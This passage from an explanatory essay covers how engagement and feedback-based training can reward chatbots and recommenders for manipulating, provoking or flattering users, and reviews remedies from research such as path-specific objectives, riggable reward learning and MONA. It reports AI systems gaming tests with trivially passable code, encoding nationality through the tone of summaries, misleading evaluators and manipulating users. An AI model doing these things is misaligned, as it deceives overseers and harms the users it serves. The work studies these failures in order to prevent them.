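| Users not pleased | 300 | 700 |
| Pleased users who rate | 2% | 20% |
| Other users who rate | 2% | 2% |
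| Thumbs-up | 14 | 60 |
| Thumbs-down | 6 | 14 |
| Approval among raters | 70% | 81% |
| Approval among all users | 70% | 30% |

If each thumbs-up counts +1 and each thumbs-down −1, reply B scores 46 and reply A scores 8, so B looks better. If everyone had rated, B would have scored −400 and A +400. B also yields 3.7 times as much data, so a model trained on both sets of ratings would learn mostly from reactions to B.

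Under thumbs ratings, strong emotion helps a reply only if the emotion is positive. If the 700 annoyed users were furious and 20% of them rated, B would get 140 thumbs-down and its approval would fall to the true 30%. Thumbs ratings therefore favour replies that thrill a few people and mildly disappoint many. If the system is trained on the number of users' replies instead, anger can help as well, because angry replies also count.

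A company can correct the bias by asking randomly chosen users to rate replies. If it asked 100 recipients of each reply and they all answered, it would expect about 70 thumbs-up for A and 30 for B, give or take five, which is easily enough to rank them. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms typically show surveys to a random sample for this reason, although the answers are sparse. Random sampling works less well if people can decline. If 60% of B's delighted users answered and only 20% of its other users did, B's approval would appear to be 56%.

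An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, shows that the two kinds of evidence can conflict. In surveys, people called the posts with the widest reach "good for the world" less often than average, and "bad for the world" more often.

Another correction is to weight each rating by the inverse of the response rate for that group of users. If 20% of delighted users and 2% of annoyed users rate, each delighted rating stands for five people and each annoyed rating for 50. Reply B's 60 thumbs-up then represent 300 people and its 14 thumbs-down represent 700, which recovers the true 30%.

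To correct for who leaves ratings, the company has to know how likely pleased and displeased users are to rate. Of the 1,000 users in its log, 60 gave a thumbs-up, 14 gave a thumbs-down and 926 did nothing. Approval would be 81% if everyone is equally likely to rate, but 30% if pleased users are ten times as likely to rate as displeased ones. The log is consistent with any figure from 6% to 98.6%, and without further assumptions the company can narrow that range only by asking some of the silent users. It could instead weight the ratings by something it already knows, such as how often people use the chatbot. That works only if pleased and displeased users who use it equally often are equally likely to rate, and it can't recover the opinions of a group that never rates.

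Response rates also change when the model changes. Suppose a new version of B excites the same 300 users so much that 40% of them rate it. It gets 120 thumbs-up, which count as 600 people under the old weights, and its estimated approval rises from 30% to 46% although it pleases no additional users. Until the company measured the rates again, training on weighted ratings would therefore still reward the chatbot for making people more eager to rate.

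### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Unbiased ratings can still reward a system for changing the people who give them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for such incentives before training. Designers draw a diagram with separate nodes for the system's decision, its reward and each other relevant factor, then add an arrow wherever one directly affects another. The system can have an incentive to control a factor if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that factor, to the reward.

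In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a feed is rewarded for a user's clicks. Its posts affect her opinions, which affect her clicks, so the feed may gain by changing her opinions. Everitt and colleagues add that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so a recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that induce strong emotions.

They prove that without such a path there is no such incentive, whatever the numbers. If there is a path, some set of numbers would produce the incentive, but the real numbers may not. The diagram also doesn't show the direction of the incentive. If angry readers closed the app, the path through anger would still be there, but the feed would gain by keeping people calm.

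Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions would then bring the feed no extra reward. The model must not learn the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered that post on its own.

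This work offers proofs and examples but no experiment on a recommender. The diagrams require designers to know what affects what, and they cannot compare the strength of two incentives or easily represent causes that change over time. The redesign can also still reward the feed for provoking the user. If she would have clicked on an enraging post before the feed influenced her, the separate model will predict that click, and the feed will be rewarded for showing her the post.

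### Taking the profit out of changing people

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues generalise this redesign. The designers first decide which parts of the world are "delicate", such as a person's political beliefs. These are parts that are easy to harm by manipulation and whose ideal state is hard to specify. Training then counts all of an action's effects on the reward except those that pass through the delicate parts.

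In their smallest test, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, and 1 if it takes the long path. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the second agent takes the short path. By the same logic, a feed trained this way would have no incentive to make readers angry, but it could still benefit from readers who were already angry.

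Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where they treated users' interests as delicate. They scored recommenders as if those interests had stayed at their starting values, developed under random recommendations, or drifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic. All three versions slowed the change in interests by a similar amount, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping reduced the change at first but increased it later.

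None of the versions stopped users' interests from changing. Even random recommendations altered them somewhat, and accurate ones altered them faster by repeating the same topics. The method also had no appreciable effect on which users stayed with the service, because the researchers had decided that winning loyalty was legitimate. A news service could therefore still improve its score by driving moderates away. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on what the designers call delicate, which is a moral decision.

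A system may also learn its goal from people while it pursues that goal. Suppose a chatbot asks each user whether she wants comfort or an argument, and it finds arguments easier to do well. If it can irritate her before it asks, it can push her towards choosing an argument, and so influence its own goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the system's behaviour can shift, on average, which goal it will learn, and unriggable if no behaviour can. The process is uninfluenceable if the system's questions only uncover facts that were already settled.

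In the running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and finds banking easier. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick the career by picking which parent to ask. If each parent's answer is instead an independent coin flip, asking either one gives an even chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the choice of parent still decides the outcome. The process is uninfluenceable only if the parents always agree.

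Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid, where an agent could collect money (worth 10 to a banker), fetch a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) or first visit a parent to ask which career to pursue. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it counted each career as half its goal, so it went straight for the money and credited itself with 4.9. It earned −0.1 when scored on the goal its parents would have given it. A chatbot could do something similar by never asking a user whether she wants to stop.

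Armstrong and colleagues propose making the agent's goal whatever the mother would say if the agent followed a fixed default plan, so nothing the agent does can change it. On the same grid, this counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. For a chatbot, the goal might be what the user would have asked for if the chatbot had never spoken to her. Nobody can observe that, so a company would have to estimate it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, but companies usually discover a reward's flaws after they deploy it.

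### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

A myopic learner has no reason to prepare people for later, but it may also be bad at anything that takes several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to avoid this by having an overseer judge how useful each step looks for the future. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step with everything that follows from it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards it with

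immediate reward + overseer's approval

Suppose a companion chatbot could start a quarrel that led the user to write long messages five turns later. Ordinary training on the whole conversation would reinforce the quarrel because of those later messages. Under MONA, the chatbot would receive only the immediate reward for the quarrel and the overseer's evaluation of it.

In the main experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a piece of code, and a judge rewarded tests that were valid and correct. The model then wrote the code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. Its training reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code that followed. The model then earned less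 reward during training but wrote better code. The researchers ran each method ten times.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used each summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. When they based approval on the result a frozen copy of the decision-maker reached by finishing the task, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. An overseer who approved a chatbot's messages by checking how long users stayed would restore the incentive in the same way.

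MONA also cannot teach a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise as good. In 2025 its designers did not recommend it for the systems of the time. They also said that it cannot fix problems that take only one step to arise, such as sycophancy, and that the system still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval.

### When provocation pays at once

Many of the provocations in the eight cases work in a single step. An enraging post draws a reply the same day, and a flattering answer gets a thumbs-up within seconds. In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, the chatbot sent only one message per conversation and still learned to manipulate.

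A short horizon can even make matters worse. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which earns more engagement now but erodes the user's trust. A recommender with a short horizon shows it every time, while one that plans further ahead does not. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

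Suppose a calm post draws a reply 4% of the time and a provocative one 6%, but each provocative post has a 1% chance of driving the reader away for good. A learner that counts only the reply to its current post always provokes. Over 100 posts, constant provocation brings 3.8 replies on average, because many readers leave early, while constant calm brings 4. A learner that maximizes replies over all 100 posts would therefore choose calm over constant provocation. But it could do better still, averaging about 4.4 replies, by staying calm for about the first 60 posts and provoking for the rest, when it has few future replies to lose.

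Lengthening the horizon removes one reason to provoke but may add another. Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects. A longer horizon lets a system discover kinds of influence that take several steps, and gives it time to recover any reward it loses while influencing people. It also lets the system's training account for long-term harm that a short horizon misses, provided that the harm eventually lowers the reward. If angry readers stay and keep replying, provoking them won't lower the reward over any horizon.

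### Other raters, later ratings and fixed data

Someone outside the conversation can rate a reply without having been flattered or provoked by it. A company can pay outside raters to judge every reply in a random sample, which removes the bias towards people who feel like rating. Google and Facebook use paid raters to score the quality of content. If the reward comes only from outside raters, the system gains nothing by upsetting a user unless the raters like the result.

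But a system can learn to exploit outside raters too. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead outside evaluators about facts and computer code. Raters may also prefer the same things as users. Meta had its annotators judge engagement, so using outside raters did not remove that goal. An outsider may know too little to judge a quarrel between a user and her sister, whereas the user may see the next day that the chatbot gave her bad advice.

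One reason to ask for ratings later is that a thumbs-up given in anger may become a thumbs-down after a night's sleep. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues describe a related proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they judge it. This addresses the one-step problems that MONA does not. However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that ratings based on outcomes can reward harmful plans that take several steps, as the loan experiment showed. They would keep the outcome out of the rating and look for other ways to deal with sycophancy.

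Delaying the rating also works only if the person can still see the harm. If a chatbot has convinced a user that her sister is an enemy, she may rate the conversation even higher a month later.

Training on fixed data removes the payoff from collecting new reactions but leaves the payoff from reward. A model that learns only from a log others have already collected cannot gain more data or more informative reactions by provoking people. But the log still records which messages drew a response, as it did in Pang and colleagues' experiment with BlenderBot.

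In practice the data seldom stay fixed. A company that trains offline, deploys the model, logs the reactions and trains offline again recreates the loop with a longer delay. Krueger and colleagues call offline training a common but "potentially brittle" way of hiding the incentive to change people, because engineers who do not know it does this may remove it by accident. Penalties on predictions can weaken the loop, and penalties for shifting preferences discourage harmful changes, but both can reduce engagement.

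### Preferences that the system can change

Each of these remedies requires a decision about whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that no simple answer works when the system can change the person judging it. In their model, a person's state of mind includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and she evaluates the same action differently in different states. A user who is furious with her sister may want a chatbot to help her write a cruel message. An hour later, she may wish it had refused. No reply would satisfy her in both states, and the chatbot's reply may affect which state she ends up in.

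They compare eight objectives, with the following results.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Hers at the end, for everything that happened | Rewards any change she comes to endorse |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Can lock in what she wanted then |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
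| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how she changes | Can leave little that the system may do |
| Myopic | Hers now, one step at a time | Allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged | One that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every state she could be in | Often permits only doing nothing |

Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him one for the first time converts him and gives the system a reward of -100, and each later one gives it a reward of 100. Under the real-time objective, converting him produces a net gain from the third step. Under the final objective, it produces a gain immediately, because the converted Bob approves of everything that led to his conversion. The initial objective protects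 him if the system first interacts with him before his conversion. If it first interacts with him afterwards, it will keep him a conspiracy theorist, and convert him again if he starts to change his mind.

Delayed ratings are close to the final objective, and Everitt and colleagues' frozen model of the user is close to the initial one, so both have these problems. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could describe a case where the influence helped Bob in a way he later valued, and people might approve of that. The numbers alone are therefore not enough to judge whether a change in someone is legitimate.

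This argument rests on invented cases, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues do not claim to have proved that a good objective is impossible, and they observe that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Some provocations may also be easier to judge than Bob's conversion. When a companion app tells a user that she may not leave, it is hard to imagine her welcoming this, either before or after it happens.

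### Selection after training

Even a good training objective governs only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform pursues a goal. The first is the ranking formula, which weights predicted actions. At the second, the platform uses launch tests, which typically run for one or two weeks, to decide whether to keep a change. At the third, it judges teams over six to 12 months by comparing users who got their changes with users who did not. The highest level consists of company-wide goals, such as the number of daily users. Fixing the ranking formula does not change the other three levels.

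Selecting the most engaging version of a chatbot can make it more provocative even if engineers remove every incentive to provoke from training and no version learns to provoke anyone there. Versions will still differ slightly in provocativeness by chance. If a company tests ten versions and keeps the most engaging, that version will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in engagement. If provocativeness has a correlation of 0.3 with engagement, that version will also be about 0.46 standard deviations more provocative than average. If each new batch starts from the last winner and varies as much as before, five rounds will raise provocativeness by about 2.3 standard deviations.

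The length of a test can change its outcome. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than among users without the change. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed without many of its usual quality measures, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most metrics and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. In both cases, relying on the early result would have led the company to choose the worse feed, even judged only by how much people used it.

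A longer test can make the calmer system look worse. In another experiment, Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed. The time they spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended, so a longer test would probably have counted more heavily against that feed. Tests of any length also miss harm that does not reduce use.

Researchers often select the version of a model with the highest reward. Williams and colleagues did this for each training run when they measured how harmful their chatbots had become, because they expected a developer to choose that version. A company that judged versions by a measure that isn't part of the reward might pick an earlier and less harmful one.

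The remedy therefore has to cover the choice between versions as well as the training of each one. In their 2022 test on the simulated news service, Farquhar and colleagues left the recommenders' ordinary training alone and changed the score that the outer loop used to decide which recommenders to copy. A real platform could likewise refuse to count engagement that it gained by changing its users, but it would first have to estimate the amount, and then reject versions that its own tests showed people used more.
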